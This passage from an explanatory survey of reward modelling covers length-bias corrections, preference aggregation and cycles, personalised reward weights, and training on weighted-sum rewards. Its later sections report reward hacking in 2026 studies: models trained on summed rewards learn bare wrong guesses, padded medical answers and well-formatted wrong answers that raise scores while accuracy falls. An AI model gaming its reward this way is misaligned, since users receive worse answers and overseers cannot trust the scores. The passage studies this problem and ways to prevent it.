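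A developer could also exploit the link between length and quality. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters. They left an answer whole only if it was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. Because the only full-length answers were very good, the regression attributed the failures to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published method includes a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced this to 12.2%.

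Both corrections are additive, so they assume that extra length shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether an answer is good or bad. Style control uses one length coefficient for all models. In AlpacaEval, the length coefficient φ can differ between models but is the same for all of one model's answers.

The assumption that length has the same effect on right and wrong answers would fail if people liked long right answers and disliked long wrong ones. Suppose each extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a right answer and subtracts 0.5 from those of a wrong one. If 80% of answers are right, a single length coefficient would be about 0.3. Subtracting it would leave long right answers with an advantage of 0.2 per unit and increase the penalty for long wrong answers from 0.5 to 0.8. If only half the answers were right, the coefficient would be close to zero and the correction would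 do almost nothing, even though length affected every vote.

### The average marginal component effect

LMSYS described its analysis as observational and planned randomised trials of length and formatting. To isolate the effect of length in such a trial, researchers could lengthen an answer without changing anything else and let people choose between the two versions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define this effect for an attribute that is either present or absent. They call it the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a term that social scientists already used for similar experiments:

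AMCE = average over z of P(a response with the attribute beats one without it, when both have the other attributes z)

Here z stands for everything else that affects the reward, including features of the prompt. The analyst chooses how to weight each z in the average, for example equally or by how often it occurs in the data. An AMCE of 50% means the attribute makes no difference on average.

If preferences are additive, the probability that the longer version wins is the same for every z, so the choice of weights doesn't affect the AMCE. But suppose the longer version wins 70% of the time when both versions are right and 40% when both are wrong. With equal weights, the AMCE is 55%. If 90% of the answers in the data are right and the analyst weights by frequency, it is 67%. Both averages are correct, but you can't tell from either that length hurts wrong answers. An additive preference with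 a length coefficient of 0.2 would also give 55%.

The two probabilities have to be reported separately to show the interaction. On the log-odds scale, extra length adds 0.85 for right answers and subtracts 0.41 for wrong ones, and the interaction is the difference, 1.25.

Estimating the AMCE from existing data requires overlap, meaning that every combination of attributes has some chance of occurring. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give answers that are both complete and succinct as an example of a rare combination.

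They tested what happens when some combinations are rare but not absent. They used responses from UltraFeedback with scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and computed the preferred response in each pair from a formula:

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction following

The preferences are therefore artificial and exactly additive. The team trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the text and the preferred responses, but not on the two scores, and varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. It then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

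| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

On familiar data, accuracy hardly depends on how correlated the two attributes were in training. On pairs that trade one attribute against the other, training on correlated attributes lowers accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8%. Even the model trained without any correlation does worse on these pairs than on familiar data, probably because the two attributes partly cancel out and leave smaller reward gaps. A reward model can therefore pass an ordinary held-out test and still have learned the weights badly. This problem is realistic, since the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

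It also matters who writes the prompts. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and receive complex answers full of jargon, but they also prefer detail. Pooled votes would therefore mix the effect of detail with the experts' tastes. Assigning prompts to raters at random would solve this, but users of a public website write their own.

### Edited responses and who judges them

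Editing responses can produce combinations of attributes that are missing from ordinary data. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) edited responses to find out what affects reward models' scores. They started from pairs in HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF and chose 15 attributes, including verbosity, correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

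For each attribute, GPT-4o first identified the relevant words in the two responses. It then rewrote either the higher-reward response to make it worse on that attribute or the lower-reward one to make it better, focusing on those words to change as little else as possible. The reward model scored the new version, and the team recorded whether the pair's order had reversed.

In one example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Making the better response vaguer lowered its reward, but it still scored higher than the other response. An edit like this, which doesn't change the order, is called a semifactual. Making the better response encourage cheating dropped its score below the other's, and an edit that reverses the order in this way is called a counterfactual. Across many pairs, the share of edits to an attribute that reverse the order indicates how sensitive a reward model is to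 that attribute.

This share also depends on the original gap in reward between the two responses. If the better response leads by 0.1, almost any harmful edit will reverse the order, but if it leads by 5, very few will. The change in reward measures an edit's effect more directly.

All the judgements in this experiment come from three small reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, so the results can show whether these models reward length, but not whether people do. Human judgements of altered answers are slower and more expensive to collect. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws, and reported a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

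| Study | Responses | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | As models wrote them | Visitors to the website |
| Dubois and colleagues | As models wrote them | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Selected to vary the correlation | A formula |
| Jiang and colleagues | Edited by GPT-4o | Three reward models |
| Wu and Aji | Written with deliberate flaws | Crowd workers, experts and language models |

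Each of Jiang and colleagues' edits targets one attribute, so measuring an interaction between two attributes also requires a version with both changed. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 2.0, a longer version 2.4, and a version with a factual error 1.0. If the reward is additive in length and correctness, a longer version with the error should score 1.4, since length adds 0.4 and the error subtracts 1.0. If it scored 0.7 instead, the interaction would be 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7.

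A reward model outputs its reward directly, so this takes only one more edit and one more score for each answer, instead of the many votes on each pair that would be needed with people.

### Why an edit changes more than one attribute

The example assumes that the longer version differs only in length. In practice, lengthening an answer means adding new facts or repetition, and shortening it means choosing what to leave out. A language model doing the editing may also make unrequested changes, such as replacing the author's plain wording with its own more polished style.

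When a language model lengthens an answer, it can also polish the prose, so comparing the original with the edited version measures the effect of both changes. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the same model rewrite the answer twice, once at the original length and once at the greater length, so that both versions have the polish. *RATE* (2025), by Reber, Richardson and colleagues, addresses imperfect rewrites in studies of reward models.

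Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, also compare two rewritten versions of each text, one with the attribute of interest and one without. They accept that the two versions will differ in other ways, and choose how often to sample each original text so that these differences cancel out on average. To find these sampling rates, they measure the other features of each version by computer, usually as an embedding, and then run an optimisation procedure.

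This invented example uses a single feature, the number of factual errors. Lengthening the first of three answers adds two errors, lengthening the second adds none, and lengthening the third removes one. If researchers use all three equally often, the long versions average a third of an error more. If they use the third answer twice as often as the first, the average difference is zero.

Balancing the average number of errors is enough if each error loses the same number of votes. If an error loses more votes in a long answer than in a short one, the estimated effect of length can still be wrong. So the method also assumes additivity, at least in its simplest form. Ben-Michael and Branson's bound on the bias includes a separate term for cases where the assumed form is wrong. This term is smaller when the sampled texts stay close to what the language model would naturally produce.

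Their method also involves a trade-off between clean comparisons and representative ones, with a setting that determines how much weight to give each. If only answers to simple questions can grow longer without gaining errors, for example, an experiment restricted to those answers would isolate the effect of length, but only for simple questions. The paper's examples are designs for hypothetical experiments, one of which concerns profanity in social media posts, so they don't provide estimates for AI responses.

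Ben-Michael and Branson describe a different approach by Imai and Nakamura (2026), who generate the texts with a model whose internal representations they can read, then control for those representations in the analysis. Developers of commercial systems often don't give this access. The method of choosing texts doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Neither approach can hold everything else fixed. Balancing more features makes it less likely that some unmeasured difference explains the votes, but also makes matching texts harder to find. If researchers balanced every feature except length, they would have no texts of different lengths to compare, because two answers that are identical in every other respect also have the same length.

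## Different people, different attribute weights

Balancing or editing texts helps to measure an average preference, but that average may not match any rater's preferences. A pooled model, which has one set of weights for all raters, can fail even if every rater's preferences are perfectly additive.

### A cycle made of additive preferences

Three responses to the same prompt have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
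|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second response | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third response | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ada cares only about accuracy, so she ranks the first response highest, then the third, then the second. Tom cares only about tone and ranks the second highest, then the first, then the third. Bea cares only about brevity and ranks the third highest, then the second, then the first. Each person ranks the responses by a weighted sum of accuracy, tone and brevity, with a weight of 1 on the attribute they care about and 0 on the other two.

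Tom and Bea prefer the second response to the first. Ada and Tom prefer the first to the third. Ada and Bea prefer the third to the second. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would have to satisfy

r(second) > r(first) > r(third) > r(second),

which is impossible for any reward model, additive or not.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these nine choices gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every pair. Any strict ranking of the responses predicts only four or five of the nine choices correctly. A model with separate attribute weights for Ada, Tom and Bea predicts all nine correctly.

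The cycle can also occur when people value all three attributes. Each response's scores add up to 6, so Ada's ranking stays the same if her weights are 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for each of the others. But noise in people's choices weakens the cycle. Suppose all three people choose according to Bradley-Terry, with a weight of 1 on their favourite attribute. Ada then picks the second response over the first 12% of the time, and Tom and Bea each do so 73% of the time, for an average of 53%. Detecting a majority that small at two standard errors would take about 1,400 votes on the pair. With a weight of 3, the average is 64%.

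### When a reward can match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that such cycles are the only obstacle to matching the majority. They assume that no pair of responses splits the group exactly 50-50. A reward that is higher for the majority's choice in every pair then exists if and only if the majority preferences are transitive, meaning they contain no cycle.

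The argument just given proves one direction. For the other, if there are no ties and no cycles, the majorities put the responses in a strict order, and their positions in that order can serve as rewards. Checking groups of three is enough, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. The theorem concerns only the order of the rewards. Bradley-Terry also requires the gaps between rewards to add up correctly, so it can fit data poorly even when the data has no cycles.

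Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses to see how common cycles might be. About 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. They also prove that with at least three labelers, each of whom ranks all the responses, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They prove this both for labelers who pick any ranking with equal probability and for labelers who draw rankings from what they call the Luce model.

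The second version has the same formula as Plackett-Luce, though it sounds more realistic than the first. Each response has a fixed strength, and a stronger response beats a weaker one more than half the time, so majorities in the whole population can't form a cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from small samples of labelers who disagree with the population by chance, and they would disappear with enough labelers if all the strengths differed. The cycle from Ada, Tom and Bea would remain even with a million people, if they were divided equally among the three tastes. One cycle among many responses matters little by itself, because a reward could still put nearly all the other pairs in the right order.

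### Hidden context and the Borda count

A model fitted to pooled comparisons can rank one response above another that the majority prefers, even when the majority's preferences contain no cycles. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. They show that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons orders the responses by their Borda count, a voting score based on how often a response beats each of the others, on average.

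The reason is a property of the best fit. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(A) to zero gives

sum over B of [share preferring A to B] = sum over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)).

So if raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any reward, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of winning against each opponent, so its average win rate is also higher. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

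Suppose three people care only about accuracy and two care only about tone.

| Response | Accuracy | Tone | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 1 | 2 | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A majority prefers response A to each of the other two, and the majority preferences contain no cycle, so some assignment of rewards would agree with every majority. But the Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest reward and predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If nobody had been shown C, A would have had a higher reward than B. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

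B may well be the better choice for this group, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank A last. But developers who use Bradley-Terry make this compromise without deciding to, and they can't tell from the fitted rewards that the raters disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of possible scores for each response instead of one number. As *PRISM-X* notes, such methods don't need to know who gave each judgement, but they can't adapt a model to an individual.

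### A weight vector for each person

Adapting to individuals requires a separate reward for each of them. The usual approach is to share the features and let the weights differ:

reward for person h = w₁(h) × f₁ + w₂(h) × f₂ + … + w_d(h) × f_d

Here f₁ to f_d are the response's feature scores, which are the same for everyone, and w₁(h) to w_d(h) are person h's weights. Three shared features and three weights per person are enough for Ada, Tom and Bea.

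Barreto and colleagues learn the features and the weights together. They start from a language model with 2 billion parameters and replace its last layer with d outputs, one per feature. Every comparison carries an anonymous label for the rater, and training adjusts the shared network and each rater's weights to predict that rater's choices. For a new person, they keep the network fixed and fit only that person's d weights, which is ordinary logistic regression.

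They also derive a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on new people. The bound depends mainly on

(variation within raters / comparisons per rater + variation between raters) / number of raters.

More comparisons per rater shrink only the first term, while more raters shrink both. Suppose both variations are 0.1 and there is money for 10,000 comparisons. The bound at 95% confidence is about 0.10 with 100 comparisons from each of 100 raters, and about 0.012 with one comparison from each of 10,000 raters. But a single comparison reveals very little about a rater's personal weights, so a developer who wants to learn good features presumably needs something in between.

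Most of the experiments used simulated users. Barreto and colleagues computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and defined a user by whether they liked or disliked each property. This gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. Each user always chooses the response with the higher total score across the properties. The model was not given the 13 properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 features and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their choices, and with 30 comparisons it adapted well.

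Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled model did not improve on the pooled model. Features that distinguish people evidently have to be learned from data that identifies each person. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

In a second experiment, existing reward models stood in for human raters, and the adaptive model had 50 comparisons from each to adapt to it. The adaptive model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. The simulated raters had been trained on human preferences and tended to agree, so the team removed every example on which two or fewer of them dissented. The results therefore apply to contested pairs, where personal weights can help most.

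### Features from unlabelled comparisons

Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) extract features from such data without further training. For about 550,000 pairs, they subtract a model's internal representation of the rejected response from its representation of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a small reward model, and the team keeps the first 100.

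A new user supplies 5 or 15 comparisons. Each direction gets a weight proportional to e^(−loss), where the loss measures how badly that direction alone predicts the user's choices. The final reward is the weighted sum.

These directions contain less information about preferences than their name, "decomposed reward models", suggests. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair reverses the signs of all the differences, but doesn't change the products from which the method computes variances and correlations. Apart from a step that centres the data, the analysis would find the same directions if every vote had gone the other way. It mainly describes how responses differ, and therefore which attributes vary together. Information about preferences comes from the user's own comparisons, and from the underlying network if that network was already a reward model.

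The "users" were benchmark categories. In the RPR benchmark, for example, one user always prefers the more humorous response and another the more scientifically rigorous one.

| Accuracy on RPR, 5 comparisons per user | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, better of two versions | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

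For the smaller model, using random directions gives 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, so most of the improvement comes from fitting weights to the user, and less than a third comes from the choice of directions. On RewardBench, with 15 comparisons per category, the smaller model gained 8.1 points over the pooled reward and the larger model gained 1.4.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, train several small reward models, or experts, on ordinary comparisons. A router combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, much like ArmoRM's gate, except that the experts aren't named in advance. Without further constraints, the router used all the experts about equally and they behaved alike. The team therefore added three penalties to the training formula. Two push the router to use few experts for any one prompt but all of them across the dataset, and the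 third pushes the experts' judgements to be uncorrelated.

On Reddit data from four broad subject areas, the penalties made the experts specialise more. Of the prompts that activated an expert most strongly, 85% came from its main area, compared with 61% without the penalties. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% without the penalties to 70.2% with them, slightly below the 70.7% of a single pooled reward.

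Wang and colleagues adapt to a user by adjusting the router with 50 comparisons. On RPR this raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for experts trained without the penalties. Each figure measures a model's improvement over its own accuracy before adaptation, not over a pooled reward, and a model that starts with lower accuracy has more room to improve.

The training formula averages the experts' choice probabilities, while the final reward averages their scores. This difference matters when people disagree. With three equally weighted experts, one each for accuracy, tone and brevity, the averaged probabilities can reproduce the cycle among Ada, Tom and Bea, but the averaged scores are equal for all three responses.

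### A list of common reasons

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a short list of features with readable names. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, told it which response had won, and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The team kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity appeared in 48%, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

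The 21 categories cover over 89% of the 4,469 labels. The paper says that they capture over 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but the figure doesn't measure how people differ, and the method doesn't estimate weights for any individual.

To check the reasons, fifty people looked at comparisons and chose explanations for the recorded votes. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. This shows the reasons are plausible, but not that they influenced the original voters. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that future work could describe each user by a combination of the 21 preferences, which would turn the list into a model of the same form as the others.

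| Study | Source of the features | Comparisons from a new person | Gain over a pooled reward | Who the "people" were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Comparisons with rater labels | 10 to 50 | Matched or beat it in most tests | Formulas and reward models |
| Luo and colleagues | Differences between responses | 5 or 15 | 1 to 19 points | Benchmark categories |
| Wang and colleagues | Experts trained on pooled comparisons | 50 | 26 points, but over the unadapted model | Benchmark categories |
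| Vodrahalli and colleagues | GPT-4o's explanations of votes | No personal weights | Not measured | Real voters, pooled |

The first three methods still assume that each person's preferences are additive, at least for a given prompt, and the fourth would too if someone fitted linear weights to its list. Personal weights on length and correctness can't express an interaction between the two, although a learned feature might. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users can't be used to test this because their preferences are additive by construction.

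### Real people, two years later

*PRISM-X* tested personalisation on the people whose data had trained the model. In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries returned, about two years after they had rated responses for PRISM. Each held conversations with four language models at once without knowing which was which:

- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- a pooled model, the same network after direct preference optimization on everyone's PRISM ratings
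- a personalised model, trained on the same ratings with an added code for each participant
- a prompted model, which received a description of the participant in words

The personal code is a weighted combination of shared components, so each participant again has a weight vector. But these weights affect the language model's input, not a sum of reward features. The experiment therefore tests personalisation in general, but not whether the reward is additive.

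| | First choice after one response | Rating compared with the base model (0 to 100) | Extra weekly payment compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | $0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | $0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The pooled model achieved about three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of 1.46 points is statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly misses significance after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.054). When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the two did not differ significantly. The payments are hypothetical amounts participants said they would pay for a subscription.

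Training added some qualities that most people like. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer first responses than the base model, and every 100 extra characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. With length held fixed, participants gave higher ratings to responses that were more specific and, to a lesser extent, more flattering. A pooled model can learn all of these preferences. The personalised model still had a significant lead over the base model after adjustment for length, so it had learned more than to write longer responses.

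### Why the gains differ so much

The simplest explanation is that the simulated users disagree far more than real ones do. If half the users like a feature and half dislike it, a pooled model is right about that feature 50% of the time, and knowing each user's taste could add up to 50 percentage points. In the original PRISM data, the estimated personal weights imply that about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. A pooled model that always favours the longer answer is right for the other 91%, so personal weights can add at most 9 points, and only where length alone decides the ranking. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, the pooled model also improved as users became more alike. Their theory implies that personal weights can even make predictions worse when everybody agrees, because a more flexible model needs more data.

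Simulated users are also perfectly consistent. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. Thirty comparisons from such people contain much less information than thirty from a simulated user. Changes in taste over two years are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still applied.

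The studies also measure different things. It is easier to improve predictions of which of two existing responses a person will choose than to improve the responses themselves. A reward model might correctly predict that someone dislikes bullet points, but this helps only if the language model would otherwise have used them. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly. *PRISM-X* suggests that when participants returned to the same topics, their prompts contained clues about their tastes, and a pooled model can learn which answers suit which prompts.

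Simulating the participants with a language model wouldn't resolve the question. In the same study, GPT-4o received each participant's profile and ranked the four conversations that the participant had held. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' overall popularity, but they reversed the order of the personalised and pooled models, which were separated by a narrow margin. It picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Simulated users like these may be adequate for choosing between pooled models, but they miss the individual differences that personalisation depends on.

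Some of the 1.46-point advantage may not come from personal data, because the personalised and pooled models also differ in their training formula and number of parameters. A better test would give some participants a model with another participant's code, since any advantage that remained would not be due to personalisation.

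## Training a model on a weighted sum, and the rules that replace it

A reward that predicts people's choices well, whether fitted to a group or to one person, can still fail when developers train a language model to maximise it. Training can make the model produce combinations of attributes that raters rarely saw. Weighted sums carry a particular risk because a gain on an attribute that is easy to improve can offset a loss on a harder one.

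### How a rare response can take over

In this invented example, a model can answer a maths problem with a bare guess, which is always brief and is right 14% of the time, or with a reasoned answer, which is never brief and is right 60% of the time. The reward gives one point for being correct and one for being brief.

| | Average for correctness | Average for brevity | Sum | Brevity counts only if the answer is correct |
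|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare guess | 0.14 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| Reasoned answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the weighted sum, guessing gets almost twice as much reward as reasoning. Under the rule in the last column, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer gets 1 and a correct brief answer gets 2. Guessing then averages 0.14 × 2 = 0.28, which is less than reasoning averages.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's original answers is a bare guess. A test set of these answers would contain hardly any guesses, so a reward that overrates guesses would lose almost no pairwise accuracy. But if the model chooses only between the two kinds of answer, penalised training multiplies the odds of guessing by e^(0.54/β), where 0.54 is the difference between the two sums. Guesses grow from 0.1% of the answers to 18% with β at 0.1, and to 98% with β at 0.05.

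The same could happen with NVIDIA's goodness score, because a model in training can learn to write helpful but mostly incorrect responses, which are almost absent from HelpSteer2.

### Three training experiments

Three studies from 2026 show this happening. All three used sums set in advance, with weights that were not fitted to human rankings.

The first, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. The reward was the weighted sum of the criteria the answer met, divided by the total available.

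The researchers then tested the model in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage measures how well an answer meets detailed criteria written for that conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

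After training, the model wrote about four times as much. One answer didn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in. Another, to "My baby has a fever", was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. An AI judge scored both measures, so the results don't directly show what clinicians would think. When judges from two model families compared medical answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

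In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct maths answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and the average length in tokens.

| Training reward | 1.7 billion parameters: solved | Length | 4 billion parameters: solved | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
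| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |

With equal weights, both models ended up giving bare guesses. The larger model was right on about 21% of single attempts and solved 22% of problems when given four attempts. Four independent guesses could have solved up to 60%, so it evidently gave nearly the same guess each time. It did worse than when it trained on correctness alone, but still better than the untrained model, perhaps because many of the untrained model's long answers reached the length limit before they were finished.

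The third study, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), used three equally weighted rewards for maths answers: accuracy, format and length. A correct answer that fails on format and length, [1, 0, 0], scores 1, the same as a wrong answer with only the right format, [0, 1, 0]. A wrong answer that satisfies both format and length scores 2, twice as much as the correct one.

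Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The two easier rewards together rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 55.9% before training and 37.5% at the end.

All three studies mainly used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes recovery difficult once short, wrong, well-formatted answers dominate, because most groups then contain few correct answers to reinforce.

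### Whether the sum is to blame

The medical criteria might have been poor, or the answers might have been too long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested these explanations by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
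| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the sum explains only part of the loss. Partial credit for each rewritten group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3), so strictness doesn't seem essential. The reward still added up the groups, and the last model in the table still wrote about three times as much as the untrained one.

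The researchers also saw the problem before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Giving the easy attribute a smaller weight can help, but how small it must be depends on the difficulty of the problems. In the maths illustration, reasoning scores higher than guessing if brevity has a weight below 0.46. On harder problems, where reasoning succeeds only 20% of the time and guesses still succeed 14% of the time, the weight would have to be below 0.06.

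GRPO makes this worse because it usually divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight incorrect answers, four brief and four long. With a brevity weight of w, the brief answers score w and the long ones score 0, so the average and standard deviation are both w/2. After the division, the brief answers get +1 and the long ones get −1, whether w is 0.5 or 0.01.

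Li and colleagues found that a weight could be safe for one model and not for another. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward for brevity with a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger model solved 61.6% of problems, almost as many as with correctness alone, but the smaller model solved 4.0%.

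They also proved a general result for a simplified model of GRPO. If one kind of answer always earns the easy reward, another kind sometimes fails to earn the hard one, and the formula treats the two rewards alike, training converges on the first kind wherever it starts. If no answer can earn both rewards, this happens even when the second kind earns the hard reward 90% of the time, because its average reward is 0.9 and the first kind's is 1.

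Yuan and colleagues kept the weighted sum but changed its weights during training, raising them for attributes whose scores were low, unstable or no longer improving. Average maths accuracy reached 60.7%, compared with 45.9% when accuracy had a fixed weight twice as large as each of the others. But only 70% of answers were in the right format, compared with 94% with equal weights.

Training on a weighted sum sometimes works. In Yuan and colleagues' study, training with equal weights raised another model's maths accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on summed criteria raised appropriateness for writing tasks by 16 points. The researchers couldn't explain why writing tasks differed, but suggested that models may work extra material into a story instead of adding it at the end.

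### What carries over to fitted weights

Weights fitted to human rankings may not produce losses of this size. People would nearly always choose a correct solution over a bare wrong guess, so the fitted weight on brevity would presumably be much smaller than the weight on correctness. But if the data contain few such pairs, the weight on brevity depends mostly on other comparisons and may be wrong for guesses.

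In any sum with positive weights, a large enough gain on one attribute can still offset a given loss on another, unless limits on the scores prevent it. Fitting the weights to human rankings makes the rates at which attributes trade off realistic for typical responses, but training can still lead the model to produce responses for which those rates are wrong.

In the experiment closest to the models in earlier sections, Yuan and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's prompts, using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For Qwen3-4B, equal weights raised the average of the three scores from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100, and changing weights raised it only slightly more, to 79.5. They point out that the three scores are highly correlated, which leaves less room to trade one against another.

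But ArmoRM also did the final scoring. These figures would also have risen if the model had learned to write wrong answers that ArmoRM scores highly for correctness. The experiment therefore shows that the three scores improved together, but it doesn't show that the responses improved.

### Products and gates

The simplest way to prevent compensation is to multiply:

reward = correctness × other attribute

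Multiplying the scores gives a reward of zero if either score is zero, which assumes that no amount of one attribute can make up for a complete lack of the other. This can still reward the wrong behaviour. In the maths illustration, multiplying correctness by brevity gives the bare guess a reward of 0.14 and the reasoned answer 0, because the reasoned answer is never brief. Li and colleagues tested the smaller of the two rewards, which equals the product when both are 0 or 1. Their models again converged on nine-token guesses and solved 14.2% and 21.9% of problems.

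A gate lets correctness count on its own. Li and colleagues' version is

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

where λ determines how much extra a brief correct answer earns. With λ at 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a brief correct answer 1. These are the values in the last column of the illustration, divided by two. Trained on this reward, the two models solved 45.3% and 58.1% of problems, 3 to 5 points less than with correctness alone, and their answers were 33% and 44% shorter. When the team combined correctness with speed for computer programs, the larger model solved 35.0% of problems with the sum and 59.5% with the gate.

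The gate requires choosing which attribute comes first. Li and colleagues briefly trained a model on each reward alone and put first the reward that changed the model's output least. In their maths experiments, the secondary rewards changed the output 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did. They assume that at least one reward has no easy shortcut, and their method doesn't handle several equally essential attributes.

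With a gate on correctness, brevity improves a correct answer but makes no difference to a wrong one, so preferential independence fails. The preferences are therefore not additive, and no sum of attribute scores can reproduce their order. The earlier product of correctness and depth was different because taking logarithms turned it into a sum with the same order.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) directly compared the product of two scores with their sum. One score was a correctness check. The other was the probability that an answer was one of a set of example answers, as estimated by a second network trained to tell the examples from the model's answers.

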